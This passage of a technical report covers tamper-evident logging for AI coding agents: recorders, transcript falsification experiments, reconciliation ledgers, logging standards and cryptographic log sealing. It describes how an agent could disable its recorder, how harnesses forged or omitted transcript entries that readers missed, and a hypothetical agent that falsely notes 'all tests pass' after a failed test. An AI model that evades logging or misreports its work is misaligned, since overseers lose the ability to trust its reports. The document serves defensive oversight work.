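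The operating system offers firmer controls. Besides the append-only file attribute, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* mentions strict permissions on log folders and mandatory access control, a system-wide policy that applies even to a file's owner. An administrator can switch these off too. Many developers can run any command as administrator, some without entering a password, and an agent that works under their account can do the same.

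The best solution is to stop running the agent with those rights. The developer can give it a separate account, or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one), and keep the recorder outside. This is somewhat less convenient, because the agent is useful partly for its access to the developer's files, tools and logins.

If the agent has to keep its full rights, the recorder can send each entry to another machine immediately. The agent could still stop the recorder, but it couldn't take back entries already sent. The receiving machine can raise an alarm when entries stop arriving, but closing the developer's laptop will also set it off.

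A proxy run by the company is particularly useful here because the model normally runs on a provider's servers. An agent that decides to kill the local recorder has to produce the command as text, which passes through the proxy before the laptop runs it. The agent might change the harness's settings to contact the provider directly, but that request will fail if the company keeps the provider's access key on the proxy.

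### Sixteen frameworks and a false transcript

Dai and colleagues studied what happens when nobody follows these rules and the harness alone writes the record. They searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Three frameworks wrote their own append-only logs, and one of these also computed a checksum for its log. The other thirteen had no such log.

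A language model made these judgements and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another vendor repeated the exercise and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks. It gave the remaining one partial credit, where the first model had given none, so neither model found a full example. People checked a sample of the audit's other findings but not this one. The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

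A hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, can still verify when the harness that writes it has falsified the transcript. The researchers added a hash chain to aider, an open-source coding agent, and then modified aider to falsify its transcript as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a closing statement that the model had never produced, saying that the agent had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

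The chain worked as designed, correctly showing that nobody had changed the transcript since aider wrote it. One can prove that an unaltered record is not necessarily complete, and the 14 runs with missing replies are a practical example.

### Whether a careful reader would notice

A close reader might still detect a false transcript. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses twice on each of fourteen programming tasks, using Claude Sonnet 5 as the model. This gave 140 runs of at most seven minutes each. Eight tasks recreated failures from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the transcripts.

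The models correctly named the software fault in 91, 74 and 81 percent of runs when they had the transcripts, but none did so in more than 17 percent when they had only the final code.

The models were much worse at judging how well the evidence supported their answers. They had to quote the passages they relied on and mark which ones had support from something other than the agent's own words. A program looked up who had written each passage. Sonnet marked 87 percent of its quotations as having such support, and the program confirmed it for 69 percent. The corresponding figures were 96 and 41 percent for Gemini, and 94 and 48 percent for DeepSeek. The program's standard was generous, since it accepted any tool output in the transcript even though the harness had written that down as well.

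For the main test, the researchers made an altered copy of each of 115 transcripts, with one item removed, rewritten (such as a failed test that now passed) or invented. To make the changes hard to spot, they showed Sonnet both versions side by side and repaired their alteration script over five rounds, until Sonnet picked the altered version in only 57.5 percent of pairs, not significantly better than guessing. DeepSeek picked it in 60.9 percent, so the changes were not perfectly hidden. Readers then saw one version at a time. Twenty people also took part, with three judging each version and the majority deciding.

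| Reader | Altered transcripts flagged | Unaltered transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found most of the alterations, but it also wrongly flagged two in five genuine transcripts. Every other reader missed more than half of the alterations. The researchers had tuned the alterations against Sonnet, which might have lowered its score unfairly. But Sonnet did no better on the pairs it had told apart in the side-by-side test (46 percent) than on those it hadn't (52 percent).

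Asking the models outright whether a transcript was faithful helped with only one kind of falsehood. Sonnet and DeepSeek each judged the 28 transcripts that aider had falsified. Sonnet flagged all 14 that contained the invented statement about the tests, whereas without the question it had quoted that statement as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. DeepSeek flagged 11 of the 14, but it also flagged 11 of 14 honest transcripts. Neither model could distinguish the transcripts with a missing reply from honest ones.

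An invented claim can look suspicious if the rest of the transcript doesn't support it, but a clean omission leaves nothing for a reviewer to notice. Operators who have a person or a model review the harness's transcripts should therefore expect to catch mistakes in the agent's work, but not omissions by the harness.

### Comparing two records

Dai and colleagues propose a recorder outside the harness that keeps its own log, which they call a ledger. The recorder has a proxy on the model's traffic and a monitor in the sandbox that logs every process started and every file changed. It also copies the harness's transcript as it is written, so any later edit to the transcript shows up as a difference from the copy.

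The method for comparing the two accounts is reconciliation. A program divides each into items, where an item is one piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call or one tool output. If L is the set of items in the ledger and T the set in the transcript, the program computes two differences:

omitted = L − T (items in the ledger that the transcript lacks)

added = T − L (items in the transcript that the ledger lacks)

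The comparison has to run in both directions because a missing reply appears only in the first difference and an invented statement only in the second. A rewritten item can appear in both, since the original is gone and the replacement has no match. The program checks for word-for-word matches, not plausibility, so making a forgery more plausible doesn't make it harder to find.

Some differences are harmless because a harness may add text of its own that never passes between it and the model, so the program needs a list of exemptions. The researchers define these by an item's position and structure, never by its wording, because a harness that falsifies entries could copy exempt wording into them.

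Reconciliation found the falsehood in all 28 runs where aider had written something false. It also found 98 of the 115 altered transcripts that the readers had missed, but this test was easy because the program could compare each altered copy with the original. An auditor has only one version of a transcript and has to set the rules before seeing it.

The researchers came closer to that situation with a new set of runs, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro operated all five harnesses. Reading one version at a time, the program found 109 of 115 alterations. With only the exemptions that the researchers had named in advance, it also wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered transcripts for added items. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the proxy has no copy of it. The researchers had foreseen this for one transcript format and, after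 reading the results, extended the exemption to two more. With every exemption in place, one false alarm remained, but that figure is weak evidence because they had adjusted the rules to the transcripts they were testing.

They therefore fixed the rules and exemptions before starting another 84 runs, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 operated three of the harnesses. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered transcripts as containing a fabricated or rewritten item. Rules that never flagged anything would also produce no false alarms, so the researchers compared 199 unaltered transcripts with ledgers from runs of different tasks, and the program flagged all 199.

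The researchers later ran the same test on the remaining two harnesses, cline and opencode. The program found 52 of 56 alterations and again raised no false alarms about added items. Five of the 52 depend on a correction the researchers made afterwards, because their original script could not read opencode's exported database properly.

The comparison in the other direction revealed a fault that nobody had planted in SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, which was leaving some tool calls out of its transcripts. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects them, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In the GPT-5.5 runs, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from SWE-agent's transcripts, and 19 of its 28 runs were missing at least one. Of the missing calls, 21 were sent in groups, 14 contained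 an argument that the harness rejects, and the researchers could not explain the other two.

The absence of the refused calls would mislead a reader who wanted to know what the agent tried to do, though not one who wanted to know what it did, since those calls never ran. If a model requested both the deletion of the backup and the reading of a file in the same reply, the transcript might later show only the file being read. In 365 unaltered transcripts from the three main sets of runs, the researchers found 33 with gaps or errors that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. A log that only the harness writes can therefore be unintentionally incomplete.

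Giving the ledger to the model readers changed how often they correctly named the fault by no more than about two percentage points on the original 140 runs. The benefit came from the mechanical comparison, so an operator who stores a second log without checking it against the first gains very little.

### Attempts to defeat the comparison

A dishonest harness might know the rules, so the researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger's contents. In each of two rounds, they asked it to add one undetectable fabrication to each of 50 transcripts. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 repeated something genuine from the same run, and all succeeded because the program checked only whether an item appeared in the ledger, not how often.

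This gap is serious because, if the migration agent's tests had passed once before they failed, a harness could copy the earlier output to a point after the last edit, and every word would still match the ledger. The researchers closed the gap with a stricter rule that lets each ledger item match only once, except for tool outputs that a harness may legitimately store twice. The revised program caught all 50 fabrications in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline transcripts from the DeepSeek runs, none of which the original rule had flagged.

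A harness can also send false results to both the model and the transcript. The researchers modified one to replace the output of a failed test with a passing result before it reached either. The proxy recorded the same false result because that was what the harness had sent, so its record matched the transcript. The sandbox monitor, however, had recorded the exit code of the test process. It exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed, and raised no alarm in 14 unmodified runs. This is the best evidence for recording at both ends, since the proxy's record alone would not have revealed the change.

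The design assumes that the operator is honest, because an operator who controls the ledger can rewrite it. The model provider's records offer a partial outside check. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For cline and opencode, which receive streamed replies, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls for cline and 234 of 316 for opencode. The copies also don't record what happened on the operator's computer, so a dishonest operator could still alter the exit codes.

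The overhead was modest. The proxy delayed each call by about a millisecond. The ledger took 2.78 times as much storage as the transcripts it checks, rather than the 1.08 times it needs in principle, mainly because two harnesses rewrite their whole transcript at every step and the recorder kept each version.

It is less clear how well the method would work for agents that run for days. No task lasted more than seven minutes, and the tests covered five coding harnesses and one operator. A long job has more restarts, summaries and sub-agents. These may each produce harmless differences that need exemptions, and any exemption might let a false entry go unnoticed.

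The ledger also records little about a run's last step. The final tool output never goes back to the model, so the only independent evidence of it is the sandbox's exit code. That is usually enough to tell whether a test run passed. But if the migration had ended with a query counting the customer records in the new tables, the ledger would show that the query succeeded without recording the count.

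## What each entry should contain

A recorder in the right place can still write entries that leave out too much to be useful. If its entry for the fifth action of the migration read only "shell command, 14:02", the entry could be genuine and unaltered but wouldn't show that the tests had failed. To reconstruct an action, a reader has to know what the agent asked for, what allowed it, what ran and what the result was. Some of this information exists before the action starts and the rest only when it ends, so the timing of the recorder's writes also matters.

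### One entry before the action and another after it

A single entry written after each action would include the action's result, such as the exit code of a failed test. But if an action crashed the computer or disabled the recorder, the log would have no record of it. An entry written afterwards is also weak evidence of a refusal. It can show that a rule was recorded as blocking the deletion of a backup, for example, but not that the rule was checked before the agent tried to delete it.

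If each action gets only one entry, written before the action, that entry survives the crash but doesn't record the outcome. The fifth entry would show only that the agent started the tests, so it would not contradict the false note "all tests pass."

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) calls for one entry before an action and another after it when the stakes are high. It is one person's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Every entry has a field stating whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. The recorder must write the entry beforehand if a rule refuses the action or refers it to a person. In systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it must also do so for any action that changes something outside the agent, moves money or hands work to another agent. A second entry then gives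 the outcome and should include the first entry's identifier. Without that link, a reader could pair the wrong entries when an agent runs several commands at once.

The March version of Sharif's draft had no such rule. The August version added one after developers who had built software on the draft pointed out the omission.

The field that marks an entry as written before an action proves little by itself, because the recorder fills it in. In the draft's sample log of a payment, an entry marked as written before a sanctions check also gives the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which could not have been measured until the check finished. It is safer for the recorder to hold back each command until the storage confirms that it has saved the first entry, because a crash erases any entry still in the computer's memory.

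If a first entry has no second, the command may still be running, the machine may have crashed, or the recorder may have failed. Sharif requires a recovery entry when the agent resumes, which marks the gap but can't show what happened during it. If the live migration stopped partway, the operator would still have to query the database to find out how many customer records had moved.

### Eight fields, and the entry for the failed test

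Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a prototype recorder whose entries have eight fields:

1. **Intent** is the action the model proposed, given as a tool name and arguments.
2. **Policy evaluation** names the automatic checks that examined the proposal, their verdicts, and the version of the rules in force.
3. **Human approval** states whether a person authorised the action, who it was, when, and what text the person saw.
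4. **Execution** is the exact command or request that ran.
5. **Effects** are the returned value, the change or the error, without the agent's interpretation.
6. **Context provenance** identifies the documents and earlier tool outputs the agent used, with hashes of the documents, and whether it was working on a test system or a live one.
7. **Code provenance** consists of hashes of the agent's software, its tools and any add-ons.
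8. **Delegation provenance** applies when another agent requested the action. It identifies that agent, the matching entry in its log and the authority it passed on.

Each entry should record both what the agent intended to run and what ran, because the harness sits between them and can change a command or run something else. It should also record code provenance, including a hash of the tool's code. This exposes a malicious add-on that takes over a trusted tool's name, because its hash would not match the genuine tool's.

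Context provenance is harder to provide than the definition suggests. A recorder can list everything that entered the model's input before the agent deleted a backup, but the list doesn't show which item prompted the deletion. Recording delegation also depends on other people's logs. In another IETF draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe that existing auditing often captures isolated system events. If one company's agent asks another company's agent to do something harmful, each log may record only part of what happened unless the entries refer to each other.

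The prototype puts all eight fields in one record, and a recorder can't complete that record until it knows the effects. An operator who wants the log to survive a crash has to split it. What has so far been the fifth entry in the migration log then becomes a pair:

| Field | Entry 5a, before the tests start | Entry 5b, after they end |
|---|---|---|
| Time and link | 14:02:10 | 14:06:41, outcome of 5a |
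| Intent | Shell tool, `make test DB=customers_copy` | |
| Policy evaluation | Rules, version 12: allowed on test systems | |
| Human approval | Not required | |
| Execution | | `make test DB=customers_copy`, process 4182 |
| Effects | | Exit code 1; 211 tests passed, 1 failed; hash of the full output |
| Context provenance | Test system; hashes of the user's request and of the output of action 4 | |
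| Code provenance | Hashes of the harness, the shell tool and the migration script | |
| Delegation provenance | No other agent involved | |

The script's hash is an addition to Bindschaedler and colleagues' definition of code provenance, which covers the agent's software and tools but not files the agent writes during the job. The agent edits the script after the failed test, so the entry for the live run would contain a different hash from the entry for the test. A reader could then see that the agent had run an untested version on the live database, without having to judge whether anyone's account of the work was honest.

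Separate fields also make a long log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in artificial logs and compared a keyword search of plain entries with a lookup by field. The keyword search for one particular safety check returned 79 entries, one of them correct. The keyword search for a delegated action returned 13, again with one correct. The field lookup returned only the correct entry each time. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because the researchers wrote both the failures and the queries, and a competent engineer would search plain logs with something better than keywords.

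### Why the arguments matter

The arguments of a tool call often determine whether an action was harmless. "Deleted a file" might refer to a temporary file or to the only backup.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's policy requires each approval to name the recipient and the hash of the attachment. On 6 March, the agent emails a document to a press address after someone clicks a confirmation in the chat window. An entry reading "email sent, user confirmed" would seem to support the firm's statement. If the entry also records the recipient and the attachment's hash, an auditor can look for a matching approval on the server that issues approvals and find that there is none. This check works only if the approval contains the same arguments as the action.

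Sharif's draft would make that comparison difficult. To protect personal data, it has the log store a hash of the arguments and forbids raw inputs and outputs. An investigator who has only the log can't find out where the email went, though someone who already has a copy of the email can hash its details and confirm a match. The hash would hide very little about the test command, because anyone could hash a few likely commands until one matched.

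Bindschaedler and colleagues deal with this by dividing each entry in two. A small record in the log holds the tool's name, the time, a sequence number and a hash of the full content. The full content, including the arguments, goes into a separate encrypted store. Sharif likewise sends developers who need the raw data to a separate system, linked to the log by the entry's identifier. Both arrangements depend on the second store. If the operator loses it, the log still proves that the agent acted at 14:02, but the details of the action are lost.

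### A fixed form for the bytes

A program computes a hash from bytes, not from meaning. These two lines give the same facts about the test run in JSON, a common text format for data:

```
{"command":"make test","exit_code":1}
{"exit_code": 1, "command": "make test"}
```

The order and spacing differ, so the hashes differ. If a database stored the first line and exported the second, the check would fail even though nobody had falsified anything. The same happens if one program writes a number as 1 and another as 1.0, or if two programs encode an accented letter differently.

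A recorder therefore has to put every entry into one fixed form before hashing it. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a strict version of CBOR, a compact binary format, because they consider JSON too prone to such variations. Sharif uses JSON with a published set of rules that fixes details such as field order, and bans every other method. Either format can work, but software built for one will reject hashes made with the other. *Verifiable ACRs*, a February 2026 draft at the IETF for records of agent conversations, describes its format in both JSON and CBOR, so developers can't yet count on a single convention.

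Changes to the list of fields cause a similar problem. The August version of Sharif's draft made the field for the time of writing mandatory, but entries that follow the March version don't have it. A checking program built for the August version must confirm that every mandatory field is present, so it will reject a genuine log from April even though the log's hash chain is intact.

It is better to leave old entries, such as those from April, unchanged and check them against the rules under which the recorder wrote them. If the operator adds the missing field to the April entries, their bytes change, their hashes no longer match, and the log looks as though someone has tampered with it. The operator would also be supplying from memory the time the recorder wrote each entry. Checking entries against their original rules requires each entry to state the version of the format. The draft has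 a field for the version of the agent's software, but neither the April nor the August version has one for the format. The August version does recommend that checking programs report each test separately, which would at least let a reader see that the entries had failed the test of their fields but passed the test of the chain.

### Whether to log the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they choose an action. Bindschaedler and colleagues log the action the model proposed but not this reasoning. They don't consider reasoning stable enough to record, because it varies between providers and between versions of a model. They also cite privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and provider contracts that may forbid customers to log it.

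One reason to keep the agent's reasoning in each entry is that it can show which of the things the agent had read prompted an action, which context provenance does not. If a fresh session deleted the backup and the model had first written "the notes say all tests pass, so the backup can go", the operator would know which note to correct. Reasoning can also contain signs of deception that the actions don't. A tool call that writes a false summary looks like any other, but the text before it might mention the failed test and a plan to leave it out.

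The objection about instability seems the weakest. Instability makes reasoning hard to compare across models, but an investigator usually wants to know what one model wrote at a particular time. Privacy is a stronger objection, since the reasoning text may repeat anything the agent has read. If a provider's contract forbids logging the reasoning, its customers have to leave it out.

The reasoning field contains generated text, which may not match what caused the action. But the model writes it before anyone questions the action, which gives it an advantage over the explanation the Replit agent gave for its deletion. An investigator can use it as a lead and check it against the other fields.

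Sharif takes a middle course, in which an entry may include a hash of the reasoning but not the text itself. The hash can show whether a text produced later is the original, but it is useless if nobody kept the text. For an agent that can do irreversible damage, it is probably best to keep the reasoning in a restricted store for long enough to investigate an incident, and to put its hash in the permanent entry. Operators who record the model's traffic through a proxy need to decide early how to handle the reasoning, because the proxy copies any that the provider sends back.

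### What the law and the draft standards require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, the duty now applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for products covered through Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws. An amending regulation of July 2026 set these dates. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, and a coding agent that moves a customer database probably isn't high-risk.

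Article 12 also gives much less detail than an engineer would need. Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim, or who should write them. An operator could comply with a log that only the harness writes. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but none of the relevant ones was final in September 2026.

ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, is an international standard in final draft. It covers common logging capabilities and requirements and includes a model of the information that logs should hold. Organisations are meant to use it with a risk management system.

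The European counterpart is prEN 18229-1, the logging part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). CEN sent the draft out for comment in May 2026 and lists publication for May 2027. The draft relies on the ISO/IEC standard for some of its requirements. Its test of a good log is close to this report's. An authority or the system's provider should be able to reconstruct enough from the log to verify that the system worked within its intended purpose. The provider decides how much traceability this requires, based partly on the harm that could result.

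CEN's definition of an "event" includes an expected change that does not happen. If the operator had specified in advance that a test run must follow every edit to the script, the missing second test run would also be an event to log. CEN defines "integrity" as both accuracy and completeness, so a supplier that promises integrity in this sense is promising far more than a hash chain can deliver.

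The IETF drafts are at different stages. Sharif's has no backing from a working group. AIMS, short for AI Identity Management System, does have one. It grew out of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* by Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho (2026), which applied existing standards for identity and permissions to agents instead of inventing new ones. It remains a draft and creates no legal duty. Another IETF draft lists the minimum audit information that the earlier version required:

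- the agent's verified identity
- the person or system on whose behalf it acts
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the decision to allow or refuse it
- the time, and an identifier that links related entries
- an assessment of the agent's security or risk
- any later correction, or withdrawal of permission

AIMS also requires audit records to be tamper-evident. But Zhao found that its minimum fields leave out the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient, so a log could satisfy the draft without containing enough information to settle the case of the press address. The minimum fields also omit the outcome, so an entry for the failed test run could satisfy the draft without the exit code.

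Operators should be careful with claims that a log format "meets" these rules. Sharif's August draft includes a checklist for Article 12, but it still gives August 2026 as the start date for the duty, even though the draft appeared several weeks after the amendment. It describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems and prEN 18229-1 as one on transparency, although both are about logging. The checklist also lists details such as the reference database and the people who verify a match as general requirements, but CEN's draft puts them in a clause on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance). Sharif's rules on when to write an entry are still useful, but the checklist is not evidence that a log complies with the Act.

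## Making changes to past entries detectable

An entry with all the right fields is good evidence only if nobody has changed it since the recorder wrote it. Suppose someone who can write to the migration log tries to hide the failed test by changing the exit code in the fifth entry from 1 to 0. The methods for detecting such a change differ mainly in what a forger would need to defeat them.

To keep the example small, each of the eight actions gets one entry here instead of a pair.

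### The hash chain and its two gaps

In a hash chain, the recorder computes each hash from the new entry and the hash before it:

```
h_i = H(h_{i-1}, entry_i)
```

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into 32 bytes. The starting value h0 can be any fixed value, such as all zeros. The recorder stores each hash beside its entry, and a reader checks the log by recomputing the hashes from the first entry onwards.

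If the forger changes only the exit code, the value the reader computes for h5 won't match the stored one. The forger can replace h5 with the new value, but the recorder computed h6 from the old h5, so the mismatch then appears at entry 6.

| What the forger rewrites | Where the check first fails |
|---|---|
| Entry 5 | Entry 5 |
| Entry 5 and h5 | Entry 6 |
| Entry 5, h5 and h6 | Entry 7 |
| Entry 5, h5, h6 and h7 | Entry 8 |
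| Entry 5 and every hash from h5 to h8 | Nowhere |

Deleting entry 5 or swapping it with entry 6 breaks the chain in the same way, and the forger can make the same repair.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits, deletions and reorderings at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. Their hash chain exposed every reordering and nine in ten of the edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because each entry in their version stores only the hash of the previous one, so no entry stores the hash of the last. However, their simulated forger did not recompute the later hashes. Computing a hash requires no secret, so a forger who can write to the file can replace them all, as in the last row of the table. Only a reader who kept the old h8 would notice.

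The forger can exploit the other gap with even less work, by deleting entries 6 to 8. The first five entries still verify because no earlier hash depends on a later entry. The log would then end with a failed test, as though the agent had stopped there and never run the script on the live database.

A chain is still worth having because it adds little delay. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype, it raised the median time to record an event from 6 to 48 microseconds, which is negligible beside a tool call that runs a test suite. The chain exposes accidental damage and careless tampering, and it reduces the whole history to one short value that someone else can keep.

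### Keys that the recorder destroys

A secret key would stop the forger from recomputing the hashes. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a fingerprint computed from both the data and a key. If the recorder adds a MAC to every entry, someone who can write to the file still can't forge an entry without the key.

But the recorder needs the key, so an intruder who takes over the recorder gets it too. If that key never changes, the intruder could reseal the entire log.

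Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solved this by changing the key after every entry. They were thinking of devices such as electronic wallets, which a thief might eventually break open and which contact the bank's computers only now and then. They published a journal version as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). Leaving out the encryption for the moment, and counting from 1, the construction works like this:

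1. Before the log starts, the recorder and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret key, A1.
2. For each entry, the recorder extends an ordinary hash chain: Y_j = H(Y_{j-1}, entry_j).
3. It seals the result with the current key: Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j).
4. It computes the next key, A_{j+1} = H(A_j), and destroys A_j.

The last step relies on a hash being easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If an intruder takes over the recorder just before entry 6, the only key left on the machine is A6. The intruder can use it to compute A7 and all later keys, but not A5, and so can't make a valid seal for a fifth entry altered to show exit code 0. The trusted machine, which still has A1, hashes it four times to get A5, recomputes the seal, and detects that the altered entry doesn't match.

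The full version also encrypts each entry with its own key, which the recorder derives from A_j and then destroys, so the intruder can't read the first five entries either. The trusted machine can rederive these keys and hand them out one at a time. An auditor could get the key to the test run but still be unable to read the rest of the log or alter any of it. The hash chain runs over the encrypted text, so the auditor can check the chain before decrypting anything.

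This method works only if the machine can erase old keys beyond recovery, which Schneier and Kelsey assume it can. They note that an intruder who arrives after the recorder has sealed an entry but before it has replaced the key can still alter that entry. Agents often run in virtual machines, and a snapshot of the machine from before entry 5 would contain A5. The operator therefore has to keep such snapshots away from the agent as carefully as the keys themselves.

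*Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001), whose first version also dates from 1998, describes a closely related scheme. It also uses a one-way function to replace the key, but it numbers the entries instead of chaining them, so a deletion from the middle shows up as a missing number. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik) credits Bellare and Yee with first defining the property that both schemes aim for. This property is usually called forward integrity, which means that an intruder can't change entries made before the break-in without detection.

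In both schemes, whoever checks the seals needs a secret that can also be used to make them. The trusted machine holds A1 and can compute every later key, so an operator who runs that machine can forge the whole log. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) used public-key cryptography, in which one key makes a signature and a different key checks it. This lets a customer verify the log without being able to forge it, but an operator who secretly kept a copy of the first signing key could still forge it.

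### What the keys cannot protect

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker has taken control, because the machine then writes whatever the attacker wants. If the coding agent had got into the recorder before the test run, it could have written exit code 0 in the fifth entry and sealed it properly with A5, and every check would have passed. Sealing doesn't prevent false entries, as the falsified aider transcripts showed.

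The log can't reliably show when the break-in happened either. An intruder might let the machine go on logging normally, then write entries about a fake attack hours later to make the takeover look more recent than it was.

Schneier and Kelsey also say that their method is unnecessary when the recorder has a fast, reliable and secure connection to a trusted machine, because it should then send each entry there as it writes it. Many agents have a connection they could use this way, since an agent whose model runs on a provider's servers can't do anything without a network. For them, the changing keys protect only the entries that wait on the local machine while the log server is unreachable. The keys matter more for an agent that runs a local model on a laptop and connects to the company's systems once a day.

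### Cutting off the end of a sealed log

Suppose the intruder who arrived just before entry 6 deletes entry 5 instead of altering it. The first four entries still have genuine seals. Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted machine to detect the loss the next time the two machines communicated. Ma and Tsudik object that the trusted machine may have no way to determine how many entries there should be.

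The intruder can't write a replacement fifth entry without the key A5, so any entry added to the shortened log will fail the check. But a log that stops after four entries looks the same as the log of a machine that crashed after the fourth action. Schneier and Kelsey have the recorder write a closing entry at the end of the job and destroy the last key. After that, a shortened log lacks its closing entry, and the intruder can't forge one at an earlier position. The log remains exposed to this attack while it is open, which may be the entire job for an agent that works for days.

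A recorder could narrow the gap by writing an entry at fixed intervals even when nothing happens. The trusted machine could then estimate how long the log should be. Ma and Tsudik think this wastes resources, but they had devices such as medical implants in mind. One extra entry a minute adds 1,440 a day, which would take up less than a megabyte at the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured.

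Ma and Tsudik also found a flaw in how Schneier and Kelsey let an auditor check a log before the trusted machine has received it. The auditor recomputes the hash chain, then sends only the last chain value and the last seal to the trusted machine for confirmation. An intruder who holds A6 can change the exit code in entry 5, recompute the chain from Y5 to Y8, and make valid seals for entries 6, 7 and 8. The chain is then consistent and the last seal is valid, so the auditor wrongly concludes that the tests passed. Z5 is the only wrong seal, and this procedure doesn't check it. Schneier and Kelsey had argued that a correct seal on the latest chain value in effect authenticates all earlier entries, but that holds only while the latest key is still secret. The trusted machine can detect the change by checking every seal once it has the full log.

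Ma and Tsudik's own design combines each new seal into a single running seal for the whole log, then erases the separate one. An intruder who wanted to cut off entry 5 would need the running seal from after entry 4, which the recorder has overwritten. However, an intruder who copied the file and its seal after entry 4 could put both back. This is another reason not to let the agent read the place where the recorder keeps them. With a single running seal, a reader who wants to check one entry also has to verify them all.

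Systemd manages services and logs on many Linux computers. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2023-31438* (2023), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, an attacker could cut short a sealed log in systemd version 253 and then resume sealing, and the integrity check would show no error. The vendor reportedly denied that any of the findings was a security vulnerability. In Schneier and Kelsey's construction, the resumed log would fail the check because its next entry would need a key that no longer exists. An operator who plans to rely on a product's sealing should probably cut a test log short, let it continue, and see whether the checking program reports an error.

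### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

Keys that change over time help against an intruder who arrives late, but not against an operator who controlled the log from the beginning. Crosby and Wallach (2009) address this harder case in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. They treat the log's keeper as untrusted and require it to prove its good behaviour repeatedly to outside auditors.

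Proving that an entry belongs to a hash-chained log can require a lot of data. To show that entry 5 belongs to a log whose latest hash is h8, the keeper has to supply h4 and entries 5 through 8. In a log with millions of entries, an auditor who wants to check one entry may have to download half the file.

A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s, arranges the hashes in pairs instead of in a line. Each entry gets a hash, each pair of hashes gets a hash of its own, and so on up to a single one at the top, the root. In this diagram the numbers give the entries that each hash covers:

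```
                         t1-8
                /                    \
            t1-4                      t5-8
          /      \                  /      \
      t1-2        t3-4          t5-6        t7-8
      /  \        /  \          /  \        /  \
    t1    t2    t3    t4      t5    t6    t7    t8
```

Suppose a customer already has the root, t1-8, and wants to know whether the tests passed. The operator sends entry 5 along with the hashes t6, t7-8 and t1-4. The customer then computes:

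```
t5   = H(0, entry 5)
t5-6 = H(1, t5, t6)
t5-8 = H(1, t5-6, t7-8)
t1-8 = H(1, t1-4, t5-8)
```

If the last line gives the root the customer already has, the log contains entry 5 at that position, with exit code 1. Changing the exit code to 0 would change t5 and therefore the root, unless the operator found two inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for a sound hash function. The 0 or 1 at the front of each hash input distinguishes entries from pairs, so nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

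Three hashes are enough because the tree has three levels above the entries. Doubling the number of entries adds one level, and so adds one hash to the proof. A log of about a million entries (2^20 is 1,048,576) therefore needs about 20 hashes per proof, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

The customer also learns very little about the other seven actions. The operator doesn't share their contents, though the customer could guess the contents of entry 6 and check the guess by hashing it.

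### Proving that today's log extends yesterday's

A proof for one entry ties that entry to one root, but doesn't by itself prevent the operator from building a new tree overnight, with a new root and a false entry 5. An auditor who comes back each day also needs to know that the new log contains the old one unchanged.

Say the auditor collected a root in the evening, when the log held six entries, and another the next day, after the live migration, when it held eight. In Crosby and Wallach's tree, the evening's root has an empty place where t7-8 will later go. The operator supplies t1-4, t5-6 and t7-8, and the auditor uses them to compute both roots:

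```
evening:   H(1, t1-4, H(1, t5-6, empty))
next day:  H(1, t1-4, H(1, t5-6, t7-8))
```

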